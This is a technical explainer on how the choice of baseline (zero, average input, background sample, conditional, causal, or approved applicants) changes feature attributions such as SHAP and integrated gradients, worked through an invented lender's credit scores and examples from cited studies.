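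In the language-model study, researchers made pairs of sentences by deleting the one word that expressed a feeling, or by adding a clause that expressed one to a neutral sentence. They then tested whether attributions could identify the internal features that had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attributions scored 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for deleted words. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The baseline may also contribute, though the study did not compare baselines. A feature that a deletion switches off drops to zero, where most features are most of the time, so it is close to the average and gets little attribution.

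### What a test score can show about a baseline

Insertion and deletion tests can show that a method misses influential features, or that its results are unstable when the baseline changes. They are much less useful for choosing between baselines, because deleting a feature means replacing it with something that is itself a baseline. For the declined applicant, the table gives the change in the score when one feature is deleted and the others stay the same, using two different replacements.

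| Deleted feature | Change if zero replaces it | Change if the average replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | +15 |
| Card utilisation | +60 | +10 |
| Late payments | +30 | 0 |
| Credit history | −15 | +12 |

These are the attributions from the two baselines with their signs reversed. If a test for the feature holding the applicant back replaces deleted values with zero, it scores the zero baseline's ranking as perfect and the average baseline's as wrong. If the test fills in averages, the result is the opposite. Neither result shows whether the applicant should be compared with zeros or with other applicants.

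The same effect may influence the published scores for images. *FRInGe* tested six networks and found that the best insertion and deletion results came from a version of integrated gradients that starts with a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. The tests also used blurring to remove pixels, which the paper suggests may have favoured this method. *FRInGe*'s own method did best on a score that also takes the size of the attributions into account, with the highest average on five of the six networks in the insertion version. It was 4.7 to 22.3 times slower than plain integrated gradients.

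Some tests try to avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average values and then trained a new network on the altered pictures, so that it could learn to ignore the replacement. This measures how much information about the correct answer the pixels carry across a collection of pictures, but it doesn't explain why a single picture got its score. They also checked whether the attributions fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Attributions do well on that test when they match what people look at, so a perfect explanation of a network that recognises boats by the water around them would fail.

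In the language-model study, the researchers tested attributions by intervening in the model. One intervention switches a feature off by setting it to zero, while the attributions measure each feature relative to its average. Switching off a feature that is already inactive changes nothing, but its attribution is usually not zero. The researchers recognised that inactive features distort the comparisons, so they repeated them with active features only. Attributions for single sentences had seemed better than attributions averaged across many sentences at ranking features by the size of their effect, but this advantage disappeared among active features.

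## A sample of the population as the baseline

The average input reduces a population to one row of numbers, which may not match any real member of it. A user can instead keep the original rows and compare the case being explained with each of them. SHAP software usually does this, using a background sample of real cases, such as past applicants, as the baseline. The attributions then account for the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the sample.

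### From a table of applicants to an attribution

A lender that wants to explain one applicant's score can use the records of 100 past applicants as the reference distribution. For each subset of the features, the software copies the applicant's values for those features into all 100 records, scores the records and averages the results. It then puts the averages into the Shapley formula. The SHAP documentation describes a feature that keeps its background values as "missing".

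Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over the rows of a sample. A full integral for each row would take many gradient calculations, so software can estimate both averages together. It picks a row $R$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at random, and finds the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $R$ to the case. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the case and the row. Over many draws, the average of these products approaches

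$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - R_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(R + \alpha(x-R)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $D$ is the background sample and $U(0,1)$ means that every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. These attributions add up to the output for the case minus the average output for the sample, though only approximately when there are few draws.

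A background sample makes statistical normality the standard of comparison, rather than the lender's idea of a good applicant. If 80 of the 100 past applicants share a value, that value stands in for the missing feature 80 times, while a rare value does so once or twice.

### Where the sample and the average input disagree

The invented lender's score is linear, so using a sample as the baseline gives the same attributions as using the sample's average. The two baselines can give different attributions when the rule has a threshold.

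Suppose the lender stops deducting one point per percentage point of utilisation and instead deducts 40 points from anyone above 50 percent. Half of the applicants use 20 percent of their limit and the other half use 80 percent. The average input is then exactly 50 percent, which gets no deduction, so an applicant at 80 percent gets an attribution of −40 when the average is the baseline. When the sample is the baseline, the same applicant gets −40 in comparisons with people at 20 percent and 0 in comparisons with people at 80 percent, an average of −20.

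| Applicant's utilisation | Deduction | Attribution against the average input | Attribution against the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 80 percent | 40 | −40 | −20 |

The declined applicant, at 60 percent, would get the same −40 and −20 as someone at 80 percent, because the rule treats the two alike. So a reference applicant counts as matching the case whenever the model treats their values the same way, even if the values differ. Expected gradients would miss this rule, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

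Attributions against the average input can also change a lot when the sample changes slightly. If slightly more applicants were at 80 percent, so that the average rose to 51, the average input would lose 40 points too. The applicant at 80 percent would then get an attribution of 0 instead of −40. The attribution against the sample would only change from −20 to about −19.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, gives a smooth example, $f(x) = (x_1-1)^2 + x_2$, in which both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average input has an output of 1, but the average output is 2 because squaring gives large deviations more weight, and collecting more data does not close this gap. Hentschel concludes that a user who wants to know why an output differs from the model's average output should not use the average input as the baseline, since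 the attributions would add up to the wrong difference.

Researchers still use different baselines for different methods in the same comparison. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested attribution methods for tabular data, using the average of the training data as the baseline for integrated gradients and 200 training rows as the baseline for SHAP. SHAP's feature rankings were closer to the known answers than those of integrated gradients on all three simulated tasks, but the test can't show how much of that advantage came from the method and how much from the baseline.

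### Why common disadvantages fade

References that match the case add nothing to an attribution, so a disadvantage that most applicants share gets a small one. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants rent their home and that the lender takes off 50 points for renting. A renter gets −50 against homeowners and 0 against other renters, and the average over the whole sample is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-50) = -5$$

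although the model takes off 50 points every time.

The effect can push the feature down the list of reasons. If the declined applicant rents, the score falls from 565 to 515, and the average score falls from 602 to 557. The attributions are −15 for income, −12 for credit history, −10 for utilisation and −5 for renting, so renting ranks last of the four reasons. Yet owning a home would add 50 points, while bringing the other three features up to the average would add only 37 in total.

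Merrick and Taly warned in 2019 that methods tied to the distribution of the data "under-attribute" features with common values. Whether renting's attribution of −5 is too small depends on the question. Renting explains little about why this applicant scored below other applicants, nearly all of whom also rent, but it explains a great deal about why the score is low at all. The small attribution fits the idea of the baseline as a normal case, but an auditor has more reason to worry, because a deduction that applied to every applicant would get an attribution of zero in every explanation, however large it was.

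### Sampling without regard to frequency

A user could prevent this fading by ignoring how common each value is. *Shapley Explanations* describes an early method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that fills each missing feature with a number drawn uniformly between its smallest and largest values in the training data. If renting is a yes/no feature and the method is equally likely to draw either answer, a renter gets −25 whether renters are common or rare.

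Drawing baseline values uniformly works badly for features with very uneven distributions, such as capital gains in Merrick and Taly's income model. Over 90 percent of the real people have no capital gains, but nearly all the uniformly drawn people have some. The model's average output was 0.82 for the uniformly drawn people and 0.24 for the real ones.

The person in the case study had many years of education, but the model gave them a very low chance of a high income. Under uniform sampling, their lack of capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, and no other feature received more than 0.04 in either direction. The explanation in effect showed how this person differed from a population that doesn't exist. Merrick and Taly treat the result as a case of irrelevant references.

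### Opposite signs that cancel

A background sample of real cases can also mislead when a feature raises the prediction in some comparisons and lowers it in others, because the effects cancel in the average. Merrick and Taly found an example in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, using as references a large set of other hours with an average prediction of 151. Temperature received an attribution of +47, and the hour of day only +3. But in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons, the hour of day had the largest attribution of any feature in absolute value. Its average was small because 9 p.m. raises the prediction compared with quiet hours and lowers it compared with busy ones.

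As a remedy, Merrick and Taly propose grouping the references before averaging. They compute attributions against each reference separately, use k-means clustering to group references with similar attributions, and average within each group. In the bicycle example, one group contained 28 percent of the references and had an average prediction of 28 rentals. Against this group, the average attribution for the hour of day was +140. Another group contained 10.5 percent of the references and had an average prediction of 375 rentals, and against it the average attribution for the hour of day was −247.

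For the income model, the five groups show both cancellation and fading:

| Share of the references | Average output | Capital gains | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

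Education gets almost nothing on average because it counts in the person's favour when they are compared with one group and against them when they are compared with others. Capital gains average about −0.03 because they get −0.70 against 4.4 percent of the references and almost nothing against the rest. Clustering recovers the pattern that uniform sampling had found and also shows that it involves few real people. More than half of the references closely resemble the person, so comparing the person with them explains almost nothing.

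Clustering has its own drawbacks. Merrick and Taly chose five groups arbitrarily, and note that more groups give a more precise but longer summary. The groups are also formed by similarity of attributions, so a group may not have a description an applicant would recognise. A lender that can send only a few reasons would still have to decide which group's comparison to report.

### How many rows are enough

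A sample is only an estimate of the population, so its attributions have a margin of error. With $N$ reference rows, the 95 percent confidence interval for an attribution is

$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the average over the single comparisons and $s_i$ is their standard deviation. This makes cancellation doubly awkward, because a feature whose attributions swing widely between references also has the widest interval.

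In the bicycle model, a random sample of 100 references gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so estimating the attribution to within 5 rentals would take roughly 2,600 references.

Software generally uses far fewer, because each extra row adds to the running time. With ten features there are 1,024 subsets, so a background of 100 rows means scoring about 100,000 hybrid inputs for each case. The defaults differ between packages:

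- SHAP uses at most 100 background rows for models in general, unless the user raises the limit. If the user supplies more, the software takes a subsample.
- For models built from decision trees, SHAP uses the background table if the user supplies one, and its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Without a table, it uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training cases went down each branch. This also changes how it treats correlated features.
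- The R package kernelshap, from ModelOriented, has since 2024 drawn 200 random rows from the cases the user wants explained, if the user supplies no background and there are at least 50 cases.

Users may not notice what these defaults do. A lender that passes SHAP 10,000 past applicants may get explanations based on 100 of them. In May 2024 the developer CloseChoice (2024) proposed, in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, that the software warn users when their table exceeds the limit. By contrast, InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* shows a warning that using 455 rows could make the calculation slow, with a suggestion to use a smaller sample or a summary.

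The R package's default can also change the population without the user intending it. Suppose a lender uses it to explain only this month's declined applicants. The references are then other declined applicants, so the faults they share get smaller attributions. If 30 percent of all applicants rented but 90 percent of declined ones did, renting would get −35 with all applicants as the baseline and −5 with only declined ones. A tree model's stored counts pose a similar problem if the lender trained the model only on people it had lent to.

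### Explanations that change from run to run

When the software draws a new sample each time, two runs can give the same applicant different reasons. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens. They kept each trained model fixed, explained the same cases five times with a different sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs.

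The leading feature changed most often on Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, when the model was a neural network designed for tables. In 42.9 percent of the comparisons, the two runs gave the largest attribution to different features. The attributions themselves changed little, but many were of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder the features. On two much smaller data sets, the usual leading feature for the same type of network stayed first in 96 to 97 percent of runs. One of these was German Credit, the source of the paper's opening example, so that example, in which two runs give a declined borrower entirely different top three reasons, is unusual for its data set.

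Hwang and colleagues rank features by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, but a lender's main reason has to count against the applicant, so the rate for real notices could be higher or lower. They also caution that the background may not cause all the variation, because the software can randomly sample subsets of features too. For Give Me Some Credit, however, they used every subset, so the background rows are the most likely source.

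A larger sample should help, and Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Some applications don't have this problem. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP gave almost identical attributions in every run on two data sets, one about customers leaving a company and one about diabetes.

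### Choosing the rows deliberately

A summary of the population gives more stable explanations than a random sample. The usual method groups the applicants with k-means and replaces each group with its centre. Merrick and Taly instead cluster the applicants' attributions. SHAP's documentation suggests the k-means summary for larger problems. Hwang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the variation between runs, but that the explanations often differed from those computed with the full training data. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 89 percent of comparisons for the k-means summary and in 6 percent for random rows.

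This is likely because the centre of a group is an average input, so it can fall on the wrong side of a threshold just as the average of the whole population can. Hwang and colleagues argue that the summary defines a different comparison, so the difference between its result and the full-data result isn't simply an error. But that comparison, though consistent, isn't the one a user needs if they want to compare the case with the population.

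The sample can also be limited to rows that resemble the case being explained. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) did this for unusual electricity use. In data from a medical clinic, this choice reduced the spread of the attributions by about 36 percent for three versions of SHAP, but in data from a shop only one version showed a statistically significant reduction. The study measured the spread across different anomalies, not repeated runs, so part of the reduction may come from attributions that no longer show differences between the anomalies.

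Hentschel proposes a background of real cases whose outputs are all close to the model's average output. The software computes the average output for the training data and finds, for example, the 100 rows with the nearest outputs. It then shifts this selection slightly up or down the range of outputs until its average is as close as possible to the overall average. The procedure involves no random draw, so it always selects the same rows for a given model and data set. In a test on handwritten digits, attributions varied by about 10 percent of their typical size across repeated random samples of 100 images, but did not vary with the fixed background.

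That result is true by construction, and any background that the user saves and reuses would achieve it. A stronger argument for the proposal is that it avoids comparing the case with references whose outputs are extreme in opposite directions. But it defines normality by the output instead of the features. In Hentschel's example, most people have an $x_1$ near 0, which contributes about 1 to the output, so they need an $x_2$ of about 1 to reach the average output of 2. The selected rows therefore average about 0.56 on $x_2$, while the population averages 0. Someone with an $x_2$ of 0, the most typical value, gets an attribution of about −0.56 for it, compared with 0 when the baseline is the whole population.

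## What is normal given the applicant's other features

A population baseline compares each of an applicant's values with those of applicants in general. An income of 40 thousand dollars is low for the invented lender, whose average applicant earns 55 thousand. But it may be ordinary for someone with only five years of credit history, since many such people are early in their careers. The leading reasons can therefore differ depending on whether the applicant's values are compared with those of all applicants or with those of applicants whose other features are similar.

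### Marginal and conditional sampling

Marginal sampling is the calculation from the previous section, which copies the case's values for the features in $S$ into the record of every reference applicant $R$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(x_S, R_{N \setminus S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(R)\bigr]$$

Conditional sampling averages only over the reference applicants who already have those values:

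$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(x_S, R_{N \setminus S}) \mid R_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(R)\bigr]$$

If $S$ contains only credit history, marginal sampling sets everyone's history to five years and leaves their incomes unchanged. Conditional sampling keeps only the people who have a five-year history, along with their incomes. Many papers call these methods interventional and observational, respectively.

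Suppose the lender's applicants with five years of history earn 45 thousand dollars on average, and those who earn 40 thousand have an average history of six years, compared with nine in the population. Utilisation and late payments are unrelated to the other features. With conditional sampling, fixing the declined applicant's income first lowers the expected score by 15 points for the income itself and by 3 × (9 − 6) = 9 points for the shorter history that tends to go with it. Fixing the history first lowers it by 12 points for the history itself and 10 points for the lower income that tends to go with it, a total of 22. Fixing both lowers it by 27, so income gets −24 if it comes first and −5 if it comes second, an average of −14.5.

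| Feature | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling | Given all other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −15 | −14.5 | −5 |
| Card utilisation | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit history | −12 | −12.5 | −3 |
| Total | −37 | −37 | −18 |

The last column compares the applicant with people who share the rest of the record, and utilisation replaces income as the leading reason. Conditional Shapley values average this column with comparisons that hold fewer features fixed, including one with the whole population, so they mix the two questions about normality. The entries in the last column add up to 19 points less than the full gap because income and history carry overlapping information, and the column counts that overlap for neither.

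### A model that hires only men

The difference is larger when the model ignores a feature. Merrick and Taly use the same moving company, with 50 percent men who lift well, 40 percent men who don't, and 10 percent women who don't, but now the model recommends every man and no woman. The case is again a man who lifts well. His output is 1 and the average output is 0.9.

| Features from the applicant | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
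|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only his sex | 1 | 1 |
| Only his lifting | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal sampling, the applicant's sex adds 0.1 in either order and his lifting adds nothing, so their attributions are 0.10 and 0. Under conditional sampling, fixing "good lifter" raises the average output to 1, because every good lifter in the population is a man. Whichever feature is fixed first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.05, with lifting credited as evidence of the applicant's sex.

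Merrick and Taly object that equal attributions hide the model's bias by suggesting that it uses both features equally. But conditional sampling can also reveal a disadvantage that marginal sampling misses, which would matter to an auditor looking for rules that work against women. Suppose the company switches to a model that recommends all good lifters and ignores sex. A woman who doesn't lift well gets an output of 0, compared with an average of 0.5. Marginal sampling assigns the whole −0.5 to her lifting. Conditional sampling assigns −0.25 each to her lifting and her sex, because no woman in this population lifts well.

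Conditional sampling is also limited to the model's outputs for feature combinations that occur in the population. The population contains no woman who lifts well, so a rule that recommends good lifters and a rule that recommends good lifters only if they are men give the same output for every real applicant, and therefore have the same conditional attributions. Marginal sampling can distinguish the rules because it includes the model's output for a hybrid input, a woman who lifts well, whom only the second rule rejects.

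### Kumar and colleagues' dilemma

Some hybrid inputs could never exist, unlike a strong woman, who is missing from the company's data but could apply tomorrow. For example, a lender's model might use card balance, card limit and utilisation, and an applicant might owe $6,000 on a $10,000 limit. Combining this applicant's balance with the limit and utilisation of someone who owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit produces a person who owes $6,000 on a $20,000 limit but has a utilisation of 10 percent instead of 30 percent.

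Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, in which one feature is the product of two others. A model has seen no inputs that break this relationship in training, so its outputs for them are weak evidence of how it treats real cases, yet they affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair. These problems don't affect the invented lender's linear score, because a feature has the same effect for possible and impossible applicants.

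Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs but creates two other problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". First, it requires the distribution of the missing features given every subset of known ones, which is over a million distributions for 20 features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown, so software has to approximate them. An explanation then depends on a model of the applicants as well as on the lender's model.

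The second problem is deciding which features to include. Suppose the lender's file also contains the opening date of the oldest account, which carries the same information as the length of credit history. Conditional sampling gives the two equal credit, even if the score uses only one. Income now comes before both of them in a third of the orders instead of half, so its attribution changes from −14.5 to

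$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-24) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-5) \approx -11.3$$

while the history and the date get about −7.8 each. Together they get −15.7, compared with −12.5 for the history alone, and a lender that reported them as one reason would now put credit history ahead of income. No applicant's score has changed. Under marginal sampling, an unused date gets zero and the other attributions stay the same.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

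Researchers had already disagreed about whether to use conditional or marginal sampling. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional sampling confuses association with causation and recommended marginal sampling for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommended conditional sampling for risk management, because marginal sampling tests the model on cases that never occur and can give implausibly large attributions to strongly correlated features.

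*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), a direct reply to Kumar and colleagues, argues that neither method is right in general. Marginal sampling suits people who want to know how a particular model works, and conditional sampling suits people who use the model to learn about the world.

Chen and colleagues illustrate fidelity to the model with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded how the predicted risk changed. The risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, but the test favours that ranking by construction. As they point out, a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is the change that results from replacing the feature with its average. The result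 shows that marginal attributions describe the model correctly, but it isn't independent evidence that they help applicants, who can rarely change one feature and leave the rest alone.

Chen and colleagues tested fidelity to the data using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because they gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with those the model had kept. Marginal attributions achieved similar results with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist can therefore handle correlation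 by choosing a different model, which is not an option for a lender that has to explain a decision it has already made.

In another test, Chen and colleagues confirm that the choice of features to explain affects the credit each one gets. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional sampling gave it credit and reduced the credit of the features the model did use. They regard this as a possible way to detect reliance on an excluded sensitive feature, though they add that simpler correlation tests can do the same.

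Practice is divided too. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard in the field, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a third version the clearest. It draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, so it also breaks the links among the missing features and creates even more unrealistic inputs. Ignoring those links may make this version easier to follow, but it doesn't make its comparisons more relevant.

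### Conditional weight of evidence

Credit analysts have their own measure of how informative a value is. In a traditional scorecard, the weight of evidence of a category, such as utilisation above 80 percent, is the logarithm of its frequency among people who defaulted divided by its frequency among people who did not. It is a population measure, so everyone in the category gets the same value. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, make it specific to the applicant's record. For a group of features $j$,

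$$W_j(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{default} \mid x)}{1-P(\text{default} \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})}{1-P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})}$$

where $x$ is the full record and $x_{-j}$ is the record without group $j$. Each term is the log odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default.

Suppose that 10 percent of applicants who share this applicant's other features default, and that adding this applicant's revolving credit information (balance, limit and utilisation) raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the revolving credit information provides 0.81 units of evidence for default (the natural logarithm of 2.25). It would provide none if the risk stayed at 10 percent, for example because the applicant's late payments had already revealed the same financial trouble.

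This is the question from the last column of the lender's table, applied to defaults instead of scores. The standard of normality is the range of revolving credit profiles among people whose records are otherwise the same, so leaving out the applicant's revolving credit information doesn't mean setting the balance to zero. Sudjianto and Burakov group balance, limit and utilisation because any two of them determine the third. If the lender assessed each one separately, given the other two, none would appear to add anything.

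The measure differs from an explanation of a score in several ways:

- It describes how informative a feature is about default, which may differ from how many points the model deducts for it. The invented lender always takes off 30 points for a late payment, even when the rest of the record makes the late payment uninformative.
- It doesn't compare the applicant with someone the lender would approve. A rise in risk from 10 to 20 percent may or may not lead to a refusal.
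- The values for different groups need not add up to anything. Two copies of the same late-payment record would each get zero, since each is redundant given the other.

For these reasons, Sudjianto and Burakov say that it is not an adverse action reason. They explain scores with a separate method that uses passing applicants as the baseline.

They tested the measure in five runs of 300,000 simulated credit records, for which they could calculate the true risks. The best estimator fits one model to the full record and a second model that predicts the first model's probabilities from the record without group $j$. Its typical error was 0.17 units for revolving credit and 0.18 for late payments, while the true values had standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.78. For instalment loans, which added little information once the rest of the record was known, it did hardly better than assuming zero evidence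 for everyone. The full model was accurate in this simulation, which helped the estimator.

The two kinds of normality can give very different results. By the traditional measure, utilisation below 20 percent was strong evidence against default, at −1.71. Given the rest of the record, its true average value was only −0.49 for people with credit files at least four years old and −0.12 for people with newer files, because a lack of late payments and credit inquiries already provided much of the same evidence. The simulation was designed so that, among people with high utilisation, a new file was less risky than an old one. The traditional measure, which averages over everyone, got the direction of the file-age evidence right in only 28 percent of cases where that evidence was substantial.

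Another test bears on the dispute about unused features. Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt on default, leaving only its correlation with other signs of financial stress. Instalment debt then provided exactly zero evidence once the other features were known. But when they averaged over all orders of adding features, as conditional Shapley values do, its average evidence for declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because nearly all of it had come from information shared with other features.

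A lender's own data can also distort the conditional standard, because the lender usually observes repayment only for the accounts it opened. If an earlier policy turned away people with high utilisation, high utilisation will be more unusual among the opened accounts than among all applicants. In the simulation, evidence from revolving credit was on average 0.54 units higher for declined applicants when the comparison used only accounts opened under the earlier policy.

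### Bringing in causal order

Conditional sampling gives a feature credit for anything it is correlated with, regardless of which causes which. Several proposals use causal knowledge to limit this. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the same restriction to gene data.

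Causal Shapley values, also called do-Shapley values, keep every order but change how the missing features respond. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines the payoff of $S$ as the expected outcome if an intervention set the features in $S$ to the case's values. The effects of those features then change, while their causes stay as they were. The "interventional" sampling described above instead changes an input to the model and leaves every other input alone.

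The hiring examples show how much these choices matter. The table assumes that sex affects lifting ability, not the reverse, and that nothing else affects both.

| Method | Men-only model, man who lifts well: sex | Lifting | Lifting-only model, woman who doesn't: sex | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
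| Causal | 0.10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The causal version gives lifting no credit in the men-only model, since making someone stronger doesn't change their sex. In the lifting-only model it gives sex a share, because sex affects the feature the model uses. The asymmetric version assigns the woman's entire disadvantage to her sex, although the model never uses it. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the payoff. A zero can mean that the model ignores a feature, or that intervening on the feature would not change the model's expected output.

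*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a case where asking what is normal given the other features gives a misleading answer. A patient who should have fasted eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In the paper's simulation, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but it is normal for a healthy person who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, so conditional Shapley values count carbohydrates as evidence against the disease. A reader might wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

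The error arises because glucose is an effect of both breakfast and diabetes. Holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias. Martin and Haufe therefore replace observation of the other features with intervention on them, so that the contribution of feature $X_j$ alongside the features in $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

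where $Y$ is the outcome and $do(S)$ means setting the features in $S$ from outside. Setting someone's glucose by intervention reveals nothing about their breakfast or their diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero. Glucose still gets credit, and the size of the breakfast still helps to interpret the reading. The method observes $X_j$ and does not intervene on it, because an intervention on both would give every feature zero here: neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in the simulation.

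Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and measured how adding a second feature changed the apparent importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it often moved the estimate far from the first feature's own association with the outcome, while intervening on it left the estimate almost unchanged. In real data on eight proteins, intervening preserved one protein's slight positive association with the target, while ordinary Shapley values made it mixed or negative. No one knows the correct attributions for the protein data, so this result illustrates the method more than it tests it. The method needs the causal graph, assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones, and requires two fitted models for every feature and every subset of the others.

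*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the causal graph from the data with a standard algorithm, again assuming no hidden variables. It draws missing features according to the graph, multiplies each feature's credit by its share of the estimated causal effects on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up. In one simulation, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero credit, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of attribution and measured its accuracy with a standard score. Causal SHAP had the highest reported score on both, but its leads over the next best method were 0.0005 and 0.0008, far smaller than the variation between runs.

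The result for coffee also has a drawback. KernelSHAP uses marginal sampling, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so the 1.95 it gives coffee means that the trained model did use coffee to predict cancer. Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even when the model relies on it. If a feature lowered an applicant's score but does not cause defaults, a lender using Causal SHAP could leave that feature out of the notice declining the application.

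## Approved and similar applicants as the baseline

The baselines so far have included people the lender turned down, but a declined applicant who asks for reasons usually has in mind a comparison with people the lender approved. A lender can use approved applicants as the baseline, but it has to decide which ones. It could use all of them, only those who barely passed, or only those whose records resemble the applicant's. It could also use a hypothetical applicant with the best possible record. In the report's invented example, the main reason for the denial changes with the baseline.

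### All approved applicants or only those who barely passed

The invented lender's average approved applicant has an income of 70 thousand dollars, a card utilisation of 25 percent, 0.2 late payments and 12 years of credit history, and scores 675. The near-cutoff applicants, who score from 620 to 635, have lower incomes, shorter histories and an average score of 626.

| Feature | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Attribution | Average near-cutoff applicant | Attribution |
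|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 70 | −30 | 45 | −5 |
| Card utilisation | 60 | 25 | −35 | 40 | −20 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.2 | −24 | 0 | −30 |
| Credit history | 5 | 12 | −21 | 7 | −6 |
| Score | 565 | 675 | −110 | 626 | −61 |

Changing the baseline from all approved applicants to only those near the cutoff changes the leading reason for the decline from card utilisation to the late payment, and moves income from second place to last. This is because applicants just above the cutoff earn little more than the declined applicant, but none of them has paid late.

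Both baselines combine the two senses of normality. The lender's rule, a prescriptive standard, determines who belongs to the group, and the averages describe what is typical of the people who meet it. The average approved applicant is a typical good customer, while the near-cutoff applicants show the least that the lender will accept. Bear and Knobe found that the amount people call normal usually lies between the average and the ideal, and so do the approved group's averages. For example, the group's average utilisation of 25 percent lies between the 50 percent average for all applicants and the 10 percent that the lender considers ideal. The parallel is only suggestive, since Bear and Knobe's experiments didn't involve credit records.

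The near-cutoff group fits the applicant's question better. The applicant fell 55 points short of the cutoff, but the attributions against all approved applicants account for 110 points. Half of that total explains why the applicant isn't well above the cutoff, which the applicant didn't ask. The attributions against near-cutoff applicants account for 61 points, close to the actual shortfall.

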